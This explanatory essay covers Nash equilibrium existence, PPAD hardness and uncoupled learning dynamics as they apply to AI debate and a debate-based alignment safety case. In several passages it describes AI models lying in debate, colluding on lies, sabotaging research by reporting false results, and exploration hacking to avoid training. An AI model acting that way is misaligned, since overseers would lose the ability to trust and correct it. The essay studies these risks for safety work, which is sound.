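# Equilibrium Existence, Equilibrium Computation and AI Oversight Games

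## What is an oversight game, and what is asked of its equilibrium?

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. An oversight game is one whose payoffs come from a judge and which developers use to train or check AI systems. Developers often train an AI system by having people rate its answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When answers are too long or too technical for that, one proposal is to have a second AI system argue against the first and to reward whichever one a judge prefers. The case for such a game usually rests on its equilibrium, a state of play in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Designers argue that play at the equilibrium is honest, and they hope that training will lead there or close to it.

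### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the best-known oversight game. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer, and the two answers may agree. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge who has seen the whole exchange picks the winner, under an instruction such as to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". Each agent maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. After training, developers can use the agents' answers without running the debate.

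"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the idea with a holiday. Asked where to go, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument without seeing every consideration for and against every destination. Because each agent had a strong incentive to choose its strongest point, the way the argument ends is evidence about the lines of argument the agents did not pursue.

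Complexity theory makes this precise for an idealised judge, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a power of the length of the question. With such a judge, optimal play in a debate of polynomial length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a single agent's answer can settle only problems in the smaller class NP. For example, suppose an agent states how many primes there are below some enormous number. It must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves is false too, and the opponent points to that half. The agents go on halving until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The theorem assumes that both agents play optimally, and Irving and colleagues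 offer it as an analogy, since they do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" rests its proposal for real debates on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treats whether this is true in a given setting as an empirical question. The paper separately states three further hopes that depend on this claim. The first is that in all Nash equilibria of the game, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that some version of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's weights in small steps, can find approximate equilibria through self-play, in which a model plays against itself or its earlier versions. The third is that debate agents at equilibrium will be about as strong as systems trained without any safety measures.

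"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine experiment, which gives evidence about honesty under strong play but doesn't test whether training would produce such play. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, a judge network named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest player and a liar who had committed to a false label took turns choosing the pixels. A tree search with 10,000 simulated continuations chose each move, and the players were not trained. Such a search is feasible for six pixels but far from feasible for paragraphs of English.

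### Strategies, equilibria and exploitability

A pure strategy fixes what a player does in every situation the rules allow. In debate, it includes a reply to every possible question and every possible exchange so far. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure strategies, and the player draws one at random. A best response is a strategy that earns the most, on average, against a given strategy of the opponent. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium point, now known as a Nash equilibrium, as a set of mixed strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

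In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. Games whose payoffs add up to another constant behave the same way. Debate is one of them, because the debaters' chances of winning add up to one. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, which would make debate general-sum, but warned that the debaters could then collude on lies that fit together.

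In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff against any opponent, and the most one player can guarantee is exactly the least the other can hold it to. This payoff is the minimax value of the game. *Equilibrium points in n person games* notes that all equilibria of such a game give the players the same expected payoffs, which need not be so in other games. The equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of the first player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the second. It therefore makes sense to speak of an equilibrium strategy for one player alone. This isn't true of two drivers choosing a side of the road, where both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, but the drivers collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

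The value of a zero-sum game also helps measure how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium play. A strategy's exploitability is what a best-responding opponent earns against it, minus what that opponent would earn at equilibrium; *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the formula. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a set of strategies, one for each player, by averaging what each player could gain by switching to a best response. This average is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

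### A debate small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a proposer answers a question and a critic can make one attack. The proposer can answer honestly, support its answer with a fabricated quote, or slip in a logical error. The critic can attack the quotes or the logic. Each number below is the chance that the judge sides with the proposer, and the critic wins otherwise.

| Proposer's answer | Critic attacks quotes | Critic attacks logic |
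|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fabricated quote | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Logical error | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The judge is fallible. It rejects an honest answer four times in ten, and it usually misses a flaw if the critic looks in the wrong place. Honesty is still the proposer's only equilibrium strategy. Averaged over the two attacks, an honest answer scores 0.6 and either dishonest answer scores 0.55. If the proposer is dishonest with probability d, its average score is 0.6 − 0.05d, and the critic can hold it to that or less by choosing the more damaging attack. The proposer can therefore guarantee 0.6 only by always being honest (d = 0). A critic who chooses between the attacks with equal probability holds the proposer to at most 0.6, so the value of the game is 0.6.

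If the critic attacks quotes with probability q, a fabricated quote earns the proposer 0.9 − 0.7q and a logical error earns 0.2 + 0.7q. The fabricated quote earns more than honesty when q is below 3/7, and the logical error earns more than honesty when q is above 4/7. Honesty is therefore a best response only when the critic attacks quotes between 3/7 and 4/7 of the time, or roughly 43% to 57%.

The payoffs give the critic no reason to stay inside that band, because against an honest proposer it wins 40% of the time whatever it attacks. If it drifts to attacking quotes 60% of the time, the proposer's payoff from a logical error is 0.62, and honesty is no longer the best response. If it attacks only quotes, that payoff is 0.9, and the critic's exploitability is 0.3. Harsanyi's *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973) offers one explanation of why an indifferent player should randomise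 in the right proportions. Small random variations in each player's payoffs, which the opponent cannot see, give the player a definite preference on each occasion, and the mixture appears only across occasions. Training has plenty of random variation, but that variation need not produce the right proportions.

Irving and colleagues foresaw a cycle of this sort. Both agents learn to be honest, then lose the ability to point out lies because there are none left, and one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues could not cite a theory predicting that self-play would converge to optimal play.

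The example also shows that an approximate equilibrium can be entirely dishonest. Suppose the proposer always cheats, with a fabricated quote half the time and a logical error the other half, while the critic tosses its coin. The proposer scores 0.55 and could gain only 0.05 by becoming honest, and the critic could gain nothing by changing its strategy, so this is a 0.05-equilibrium. If the proposer instead cheats one time in five, divided equally between the two flaws, the result is a 0.01-equilibrium. How honest an approximate equilibrium is depends on how heavily the judge's decisions penalise dishonesty. Irving and colleagues accordingly treat whether near-optimal play is honest and whether such play can be found as separate questions.

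### What Nash's theorem proves

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His 1951 proof starts from an arbitrary set of mixed strategies and a rule for adjusting them. For each pure strategy, the rule calculates how much more it would earn than the player's current mixture, counting a loss as zero. It then adds these gains to the strategies' probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. In the debate above, if the proposer starts out honest and the critic attacks only quotes, a logical error would gain the proposer 0.3. The rule therefore cuts the probability of honesty from 1 to 1/1.3, about 0.77, and gives the remaining 0.23 to the logical error. The critic earns the same from both attacks, so its strategy doesn't change.

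The rule is continuous, so small changes in the input strategies make only small changes in the output. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous rule of this kind must leave at least one point unmoved. An unmoved point is an equilibrium, because no player can gain there by changing strategy. Each player uses at least one strategy that earns no more than the player's average, so the rule adds nothing to that strategy's share before rescaling. If another strategy earned more than the average, the rescaling would shrink the first one's share and the point would move.

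All of this shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no practical way to find it. Brouwer's theorem does not locate the fixed point, and Nash did not claim that repeating the adjustment leads to it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, computer scientists who studied how hard equilibria are to compute, describe Brouwer's original proof as "notoriously nonconstructive". They add that a later combinatorial proof suggests an algorithm, but its running time grows exponentially.

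### What a safety case asks of training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre without outside connections, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

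1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any approximate global equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate does not drift past a slightly larger figure ε, because debate training continues.
4. An error rate of ε is too low for the system to cause an unacceptable outcome in that setting.

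The sketch uses a variant called prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks an argument into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. Buhl and colleagues do not think their argument is strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that work on alignment has tended to use safety cases to justify a finished system, whereas established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Buhl and colleagues answer part of this objection by continuing training during deployment, but that makes their argument depend even more on what training achieves.

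Their claim that training has reached an equilibrium contains four separate questions, and evidence on one may be worth little on another.

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for a debate with a limit on the number and length of statements, because there are finitely many possible plans. Buhl and colleagues need a narrower kind of equilibrium, defined over policies or the model weights that produce them, in which neither debater can improve its expected payoff by switching policy. They also require that the estimator use at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. Nash's theorem covers neither condition, and they ask for a proof that such an equilibrium exists. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems, leaves open whether other ways of modelling players with limited computing power would give debate different equilibria.

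The equilibrium of the three-by-two debate takes a few lines of algebra to compute, and efficient methods exist for any two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs fit in a table. For general-sum games, finding an equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. "The best supercomputers may not be able to find it", Daskalakis says of such an equilibrium in Plus' *Elusive equilibria*, an article for general readers. Debate is zero-sum, but a table of its payoffs would need a row for every complete plan of argument. Buhl and colleagues cite fast algorithms for tabular games in which one player commits first and the other responds, but they call this weak evidence because their game is not tabular. They also suspect that debate may be slow to solve in practice, since turning a model's rules of thumb into a deductive argument might take a very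 large tree of claims.

**Does training reach an equilibrium?** Diminishing returns from further training, together with reasonable-looking outputs, would be evidence of a local equilibrium, where training no longer finds improvements near the current policies. A global equilibrium rules out improvements anywhere. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the same research programme, Pfau points out that efficient convergence has been proved for convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, but that modern models usually fall outside that setting. UK AISI's research agenda likewise treats the step from converged training to equilibrium as still needing justification. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model does not try certain strategies that would earn high reward, so training never reinforces them. They say that ranking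 it above the other dangers is mostly a hunch, and they leave the space for evidence blank.

Measuring exploitability exactly requires an exact best response. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), computing one is barely feasible for two-player limit poker, which has around 10¹⁴ decision points, and intractable for the much larger no-limit game. The alternative is to train an opponent against the frozen player and measure how much it wins. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the estimator continues training while the prover's policy stays fixed. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is evidence against exploration hacking by the prover. In the small example, an honest proposer passes because it scores 0.6 whatever the critic learns. Detecting a critic who attacks only quotes requires the reverse test, in which the critic is frozen and a proposer is trained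 against it.

A trained opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since its training may have missed a better reply. If both debaters are copies of one model, the opponent may avoid the same arguments as the player being tested. Buhl and colleagues suggest several further checks, such as trying to predict from a model's internals whether it has stopped exploring, but they know of no robust way to obtain the guarantee and call this a major gap in their sketch.

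## How hard is it to compute a Nash equilibrium?

The difficulty depends on whether the game is zero-sum. When a table lists every payoff, linear programming can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game quickly, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every table for general-sum games. Changing how the judge rewards the debaters can turn a zero-sum debate into a general-sum game.

### Zero-sum games as linear programs

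A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, while other weighted sums stay within fixed limits. In the three-by-two debate, let h, f and l be the probabilities with which the proposer answers honestly, fabricates a quote and slips in a logical error, and let v be the payoff that this mixture guarantees. The proposer's problem is to maximise v subject to:

- 0.6h + 0.2f + 0.9l ≥ v (the critic attacks quotes)
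- 0.6h + 0.9f + 0.2l ≥ v (the critic attacks logic)
- h + f + l = 1, with none of the three negative

Averaging the two inequalities confirms the earlier answer, h = 1 and v = 0.6. In the mirror-image program, the critic chooses the probability of attacking quotes to minimize an upper bound on the proposer's payoff, with one inequality for each of the proposer's three answers. The lowest possible bound is also 0.6, and any probability from 3/7 to 4/7 achieves it. Because the two values match, each solution is a proof that the other is optimal.

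A larger game needs one probability for every row of the table and one inequality for every column. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium. As Daskalakis and colleagues recount, mathematicians took two decades to see that his theorem amounts to linear programming duality, the matching of the two solutions just described, and three more decades to prove that computers can solve linear programs efficiently.

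Irving and colleagues hoped that every equilibrium of debate would be honest. For a game small enough to write down, a second linear program can check this. It fixes v at the value of the game, 0.6, and maximises f + l, the probability of a dishonest answer. The maximum is 0, so honesty is the proposer's only equilibrium strategy. With v fixed at 0.59, the maximum is 0.2, so a proposer whose exploitability is at most 0.01 answers dishonestly at most a fifth of the time. The safety case sketch needs a bound of this kind to support its claim that approximate equilibria contain few mistakes.

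Linear programming also gives approximate equilibria when payoffs are nearly zero-sum. Suppose the judge gives each debater a bonus of up to 0.02 for seeming honest, on top of its chance of winning. If we solve the game without the bonus, neither debater can gain more than 0.02 by changing strategy, because a change could increase only its bonus. Larger shared rewards require a different method.

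### What changes in a general-sum game

In a zero-sum game the proposer can plan for the worst case, because the critic's best attack is also the worst one for the proposer. In a general-sum game the critic pursues its own payoff, which may have little to do with hurting the proposer. The two players' mixtures must then be best responses to each other. If we knew which strategies each player uses with positive probability, a linear program could find the probabilities. But there are 21 combinations of strategy sets to try in the three-by-two debate, and about 10³⁰ in a game with 50 strategies per player.

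Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The standard starting point is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Daskalakis and colleagues explain why this approach fails for Nash equilibria. A reduction from satisfiability would turn each formula into a game, and any equilibrium of the game would reveal either a satisfying assignment or that none exists. Since every game has an equilibrium, every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable. This would imply that NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

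### The end-of-line problem

Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for problems whose solutions exist because of a fact about finite diagrams of points and arrows. If each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, the diagram consists of lines, closed loops and isolated points, and every line that has a start also has an end.

The end-of-line problem encodes such a diagram in two small circuits. The points are all strings of n bits. For each string, one circuit, S, outputs a candidate successor, and the other, P, outputs a candidate predecessor. An arrow runs from x to y when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. The string of all zeros has a successor but no predecessor, so it starts a line. The task is to find any other string where a line starts or ends. With three bits, for example, one line might run 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, a second might run 010 → 100, and the remaining two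 strings might form a loop. The valid answers are then 110, 100 and 010.

With three bits anyone can follow the arrows, but with 100 bits the line from the all-zeros string may have 10³⁰ steps, even though the circuits stay small. PPAD consists of every search problem that reduces in polynomial time to end-of-line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it.

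Daskalakis and colleagues show how to turn the search for an equilibrium into a walk along such a line. They divide the space of mixed strategies into tiny cells and label each corner of a cell with a strategy whose probability Nash's adjustment rule cuts the most. A procedure from earlier work on fixed points moves from a known starting cell to one neighbour after another. It can stop only in a cell whose corner labels include all of one player's strategies. In such a cell even the biggest cut is close to zero, because that player's changes in probability sum to zero and vary little across the cell. Nash's rule therefore barely moves any point in the cell, so every point there is an approximate equilibrium.

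### Building a game from a line

The walk shows that finding an equilibrium is no harder than end-of-line. Proving that it is equally hard also requires a way to turn any end-of-line problem into a game whose equilibria give a solution to that problem.

Daskalakis and colleagues first draw the lines inside a three-dimensional cube, as bent wires that never come close to crossing. They cut the cube into tiny cells and assign each cell one of four small pushes. Cells away from the wires push diagonally towards one corner. Cells touching a wire use the other three pushes, one along each axis, arranged to insulate the wire on all sides. The resulting function moves each point by the push at its location. A point can stay fixed only where all four pushes meet and cancel, which happens only where the insulation stops, at an end of a wire other than the known start. Finding a fixed point of this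 function therefore solves the original problem.

The second step makes players compute the function. Three players with two strategies each, 0 and 1, represent a point in the cube, and each player's probability of choosing 1 is one coordinate. Other players do arithmetic on these probabilities in small groups called gadgets. One gadget halves a number using an input player, a referee and an output player. The referee earns half the input player's probability if it chooses 0, and the output player's probability if it chooses 1. The output player earns a point for choosing differently from the referee. Suppose the input player's probability is 0.8. If the output player's probability is 0.5, the referee earns more from 1 (0.5 against 0.4), so it chooses 1, and the output player's best response is to always choose 0. If the output player's probability is below 0.4, the referee chooses 0, and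 the output player's best response is to always choose 1. Only 0.4 is stable, because the referee is then indifferent and can choose each strategy with probability 1/2, which leaves the output player indifferent too.

Other gadgets add, multiply and compare. The comparison gadget is unreliable when its two inputs are equal, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that no gadget can avoid this. They get around the problem by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results. The output then feeds back to the three players who represent the point, so the system is in equilibrium only if the function maps the point to itself.

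This game has many players, but each one's payoff depends on only a few others, so in the final step three players can represent all of them, each choosing on behalf of a group. Chen and Deng proved a few months later that two players are enough. A fast algorithm for two-player general-sum games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the equilibria are hard to find because each one simulates the end-of-line circuits gate by gate.

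### How much approximation helps

In some three-player games, every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, which can't be written exactly as fractions or decimals, so Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for approximate equilibria with an exponentially small ε. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved hardness for two-player games even when ε shrinks only as fast as one over a power of n, the number of strategies. These results leave open whether the problem is easy for a fixed ε, such as 0.01 with payoffs between 0 and 1.

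Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem easier. *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) proves that every two-player game with n strategies per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player picks uniformly at random from a list of about 12 ln n / ε² strategies, possibly with repeats. The proof takes an exact equilibrium and draws such a list at random from each player's mixture. A strategy's payoff against the list is an average of many independent draws, so it is usually close to its payoff against the full mixture. For any given strategy, the chance that the first payoff exceeds the second by ε/2 or more is at most 1/n⁶. Adding up this and similar chances of failure over all strategies gives a total below 1, so at least one pair of lists works. An algorithm can find such a pair without knowing the exact equilibrium by checking every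 pair of lists of this length.

For a fixed ε, the search takes about n^(log n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial time. If n is 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, far more than the 10⁹ of a cubic algorithm but far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ of an exponential one. The constants are large, so with ε = 0.1 the list is shorter than the full set of strategies only when n exceeds about 11,000.

Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that, for some small constant ε, no algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game in much less than quasi-polynomial time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. This hypothesis is roughly the claim that end-of-line takes exponential time. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) shows where the quasi-polynomial figure comes from, using a different unproved conjecture.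 It starts from a game with about n players on each of two sides and replaces each side with a single player. Each new player picks a block of √n of the original players and a strategy for each of them, which gives about N = 2^√n options. Because log N is about √n, N^(log N) is about 2ⁿ. A much faster method for the two-player game would therefore solve the original game in less than exponential time.

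The assumption behind Rubinstein's bound, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, may be false. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint dated 25 October 2026 and titled "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False". The ordinary hypothesis concerns satisfiability, not end-of-line. But a formula can express the condition that a string ends a line, so a sufficiently fast algorithm for satisfiability would also refute the PPAD version. What remains of the bound depends on whether the preprint is correct and how fast an algorithm it implies. The PPAD-completeness results do not use either hypothesis.

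The best guarantee from a polynomial-time algorithm is much weaker. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reaches an ε of about 0.31, down from 1/3 in earlier work. If payoffs are chances of winning, a player at such an approximate equilibrium might still raise its chance by about 31 percentage points by changing strategy. We can't infer much about honesty from so loose a guarantee, since even a 0.05-equilibrium of the three-by-two debate can be entirely dishonest. Daskalakis and colleagues also warn that an approximate equilibrium need not be near any exact one.

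### Equilibria with a wanted property

A designer of an oversight game wants an honest equilibrium, so finding an arbitrary one may not help. In general-sum games, requiring the equilibrium to have a particular property makes the problem harder. Gilboa and Zemel proved the first results of this kind in the 1980s. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* gives a single construction that yields hardness results for many properties.

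Conitzer and Sandholm turn a logical formula into a two-player game. Each player can name a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable or a clause of the formula, or choose a fallback strategy. Both players choosing the fallback is always an equilibrium. If both name literals that don't contradict each other, they earn 1 each, which is more than they get from the fallback. But a player who names a clause earns more still against an opponent whose literals all miss that clause, and naming a variable exploits an opponent who leaves the variable out. Naming literals can therefore be an equilibrium only if those literals satisfy the whole formula. An equilibrium with a total payoff of 2 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether there is one is NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium. *A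 survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that deciding whether some equilibrium uses a given strategy is NP-hard too.

Suppose that the literals stand for honest arguments and the fallback for a tacit agreement between the debaters not to challenge each other's claims. An algorithm could then correctly return the fallback as an equilibrium without revealing whether an honest equilibrium exists. Rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, as Irving and colleagues considered, could create a game of this type. In a zero-sum debate whose payoff table is written out, the second linear program above determines whether an honest equilibrium exists.

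For every exact equilibrium, the search by Lipton and colleagues finds an approximate one whose payoffs differ from the exact payoffs by less than ε. A designer who cares about payoffs can therefore look for a good equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, although a similar payoff does not guarantee a similar level of honesty. Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can also be easier than NP-hard. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) considers two-player games without ties, where each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1 that depends on the payoffs of the strategies in use. Finding one with index +1 is as hard as a version of end-of-line that accepts only the end of a line, not the start of a second one. This version defines the class PPADS, which appears to be larger than PPAD.

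### Is PPAD really hard?

Nobody has proved that PPAD contains hard problems, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP. The best evidence that it does comes from cryptography. A cryptographer can represent a long computation as a line of strings, each recording the state after one more step, and add a way for anyone to verify that a string belongs at its position. Finding the end of the line then amounts to finishing the computation. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen did this in 2015 with indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong method of hiding how a program works, according to *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026).

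Later results need weaker assumptions. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) relies on a widely believed complexity assumption and the hardness of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations with added noise. Batziou and colleagues also describe a 2026 result by Choudhuri that relies on another lattice problem and does not need public-key encryption. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every party access to a truly random function, and proves that a solver who queries it only polynomially many times has a negligible chance of solving the paper's PPAD problems. However, a random function is an idealisation, and nobody knows whether a well-studied cryptographic assumption can replace it in this proof.

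This evidence makes it unlikely that any algorithm, including training, can find equilibria quickly in all general-sum games. Daskalakis and colleagues make the same point about economics: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market."

The hardness results concern families of ever larger games, so they don't show that a particular oversight game is hard. The known hard families are built from gadgets that simulate circuits, and a table of judges' verdicts may look nothing like them. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, can take exponential time in the worst case but appears to be efficient in practice, as Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge. Lipton and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium is easy to compute when both payoff tables have low rank. The tables would have low rank if, for instance, each payoff were a sum of a few terms,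 each the product of a score for the proposer's move and a score for the critic's.

*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* notes that Chen, Deng and Teng proved the problem stays hard even when small random changes disturb the payoffs, unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD problems quickly. A little noise is therefore not enough to make the hard games easy. But games near a deliberately hard table are not a sample of the games developers would build. Showing that a general-sum version of debate is hard would require building the gadgets out of arguments and a judge's verdicts on them, while showing that it is easy would require finding a feature of those verdicts, such as low rank, that an algorithm can use. For zero-sum debate, the difficulty is the size of the table, not the hardness of PPAD.

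## Can players who know only their own payoffs learn a Nash equilibrium?

An algorithm that solves a game is given every player's payoffs, but players who learn by playing the game repeatedly can usually see only each other's actions and their own payoffs. No smooth, deterministic learning rule that doesn't use the other players' payoffs reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Some random rules do, but in some games they need an enormous number of rounds. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because each player can work out the other's payoffs from its own.

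### What an uncoupled rule cannot do

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy depends only on the players' current strategies and that player's own payoffs. If developers train two separate models to debate, for example, the proposer's updates depend on the critic's arguments and the proposer's own rewards. Changing the critic's rewards would not change the proposer's updates until the critic began to argue differently. A rule that computes the equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it always reaches it, but the rule is not uncoupled, because each player needs to know everyone's payoffs to find the direction.

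A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule can guarantee both that play converges to a Nash equilibrium and that small displacements from it die out, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

The proof for games with finitely many strategies starts from a three-player game that James Jordan introduced. Each player chooses 0 or 1 and earns a point for choosing differently from the next player, with player 1 coming after player 3. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Raising player 3's payoff slightly for one of the two ways of mismatching player 1 changes the equilibrium. Player 3 is then indifferent between 0 and 1 only if player 1's probability of choosing 0 shifts, say to 0.51, while the other two players still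 choose 0 with probability 0.5.

A rule that converges in the new game must keep player 1's probability unchanged at this point. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep that probability unchanged there in Jordan's game, where the point is not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to any probability near 0.5 and to each of the three players, so a player slightly away from 0.5 never moves back while the other two are at 0.5.

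The equilibrium therefore cannot be stable. Close to it, a smooth rule behaves like a linear one, and a three-by-three matrix gives each player's movement in response to each player's displacement. Displacements die out only if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which measure each player's response to its own displacement. These entries are all zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and at least one has a nonnegative real part.

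The argument requires only an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a two-player version in which each player picks a point in a disc. Earlier researchers had shown that particular rules, such as always moving towards a better reply, fail. Hart and Mas-Colell assume nothing about whether players try to improve their payoffs, so they attribute the failure to the missing information.

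### Random search

Players who may move at random can search until they reach an equilibrium and then stay there. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, since each can check only whether its own move is a best response. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) studied how much the players must remember to reach an equilibrium despite this.

Players who remember only the last round cannot always learn a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises. A player who is playing a best response has to stay put, because the current moves would be the only pure equilibrium of some other game in which that player has the same payoffs. In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples, both players have to change their moves to reach the pure equilibrium. Once one of them has, the other is playing a best response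 and never moves.

Players who remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. If nobody's move changed between those rounds and a player's own move was a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks any of their moves at random. Moves that do not form an equilibrium cannot last, because at least one player will randomise again. Once an equilibrium occurs twice in a row, the players repeat it forever. Random play eventually produces this, but if two players have 1,000 strategies each and the game has a single pure equilibrium, random moves hit it about once in a million rounds.

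For mixed equilibria, the players compare blocks of rounds. Each player treats the frequencies of everyone's moves in the latest block as their mixed strategies. If the players have just played the same block twice and a player's own frequencies are nearly a best response, that player keeps repeating its part of the block. Otherwise it moves at random. By Hart and Mas-Colell's formula, blocks of 100 rounds are long enough to guarantee a 0.1-equilibrium of the three-by-two debate from earlier sections. That game has six combinations of moves, so the players would need about 10⁷⁸ rounds to repeat a block of 100 by chance. Shorter blocks might be enough, but the formula does not guarantee it.

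The search also doesn't favor honest equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the more mixed an approximate equilibrium is, the more likely the search is to end there. In the three-by-two debate, it would accept a pair of strategies in which the proposer picks each of the three answers equally often and the critic tosses a coin, even though two-thirds of the proposer's answers would then be dishonest.

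*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives a rule that needs even less information. Each player sees only its own payoffs and need not know that it has an opponent. It plays one mixed strategy for a "day" of many rounds, except in a small, randomly chosen fraction of them, when it tries an arbitrary action. At the end of the day, it compares each action's average payoff in the trial rounds with the player's average payoff in the other rounds. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random from a fine grid, where every strategy has some chance of being drawn. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.

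Foster and Young prove that, for any two-player game and any ε, the rule's settings can be chosen so that the players are eventually in an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε on any given day. The players don't know when they have reached an equilibrium, and a run of unlucky payoffs can make them leave it, so the proof shows that they take much less time to find an approximate equilibrium than to abandon one. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in general finite games.

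With Foster and Young's explicit settings, a single day of the three-by-two debate with ε = 0.1 must last more than 10¹⁸ rounds. The rule may work with far shorter days, but the proof would not cover them.

Both proofs rely on players trying strategies that look bad. Hart and Mas-Colell call "exhaustive experimentation" a key ingredient, and point out that convergence fails again if players merely avoid their currently worst action. In Jordan's game, where each player has two actions, this leaves only best responses, which do not converge to the equilibrium. Gradient training shifts probability towards whatever currently earns more, so it resembles these restricted rules more than random search. Exploration hacking, the danger that most worries Buhl and colleagues, would move training even further from the proofs' conditions, because the model would avoid some strategies altogether.

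### Why every uncoupled rule is slow in some games

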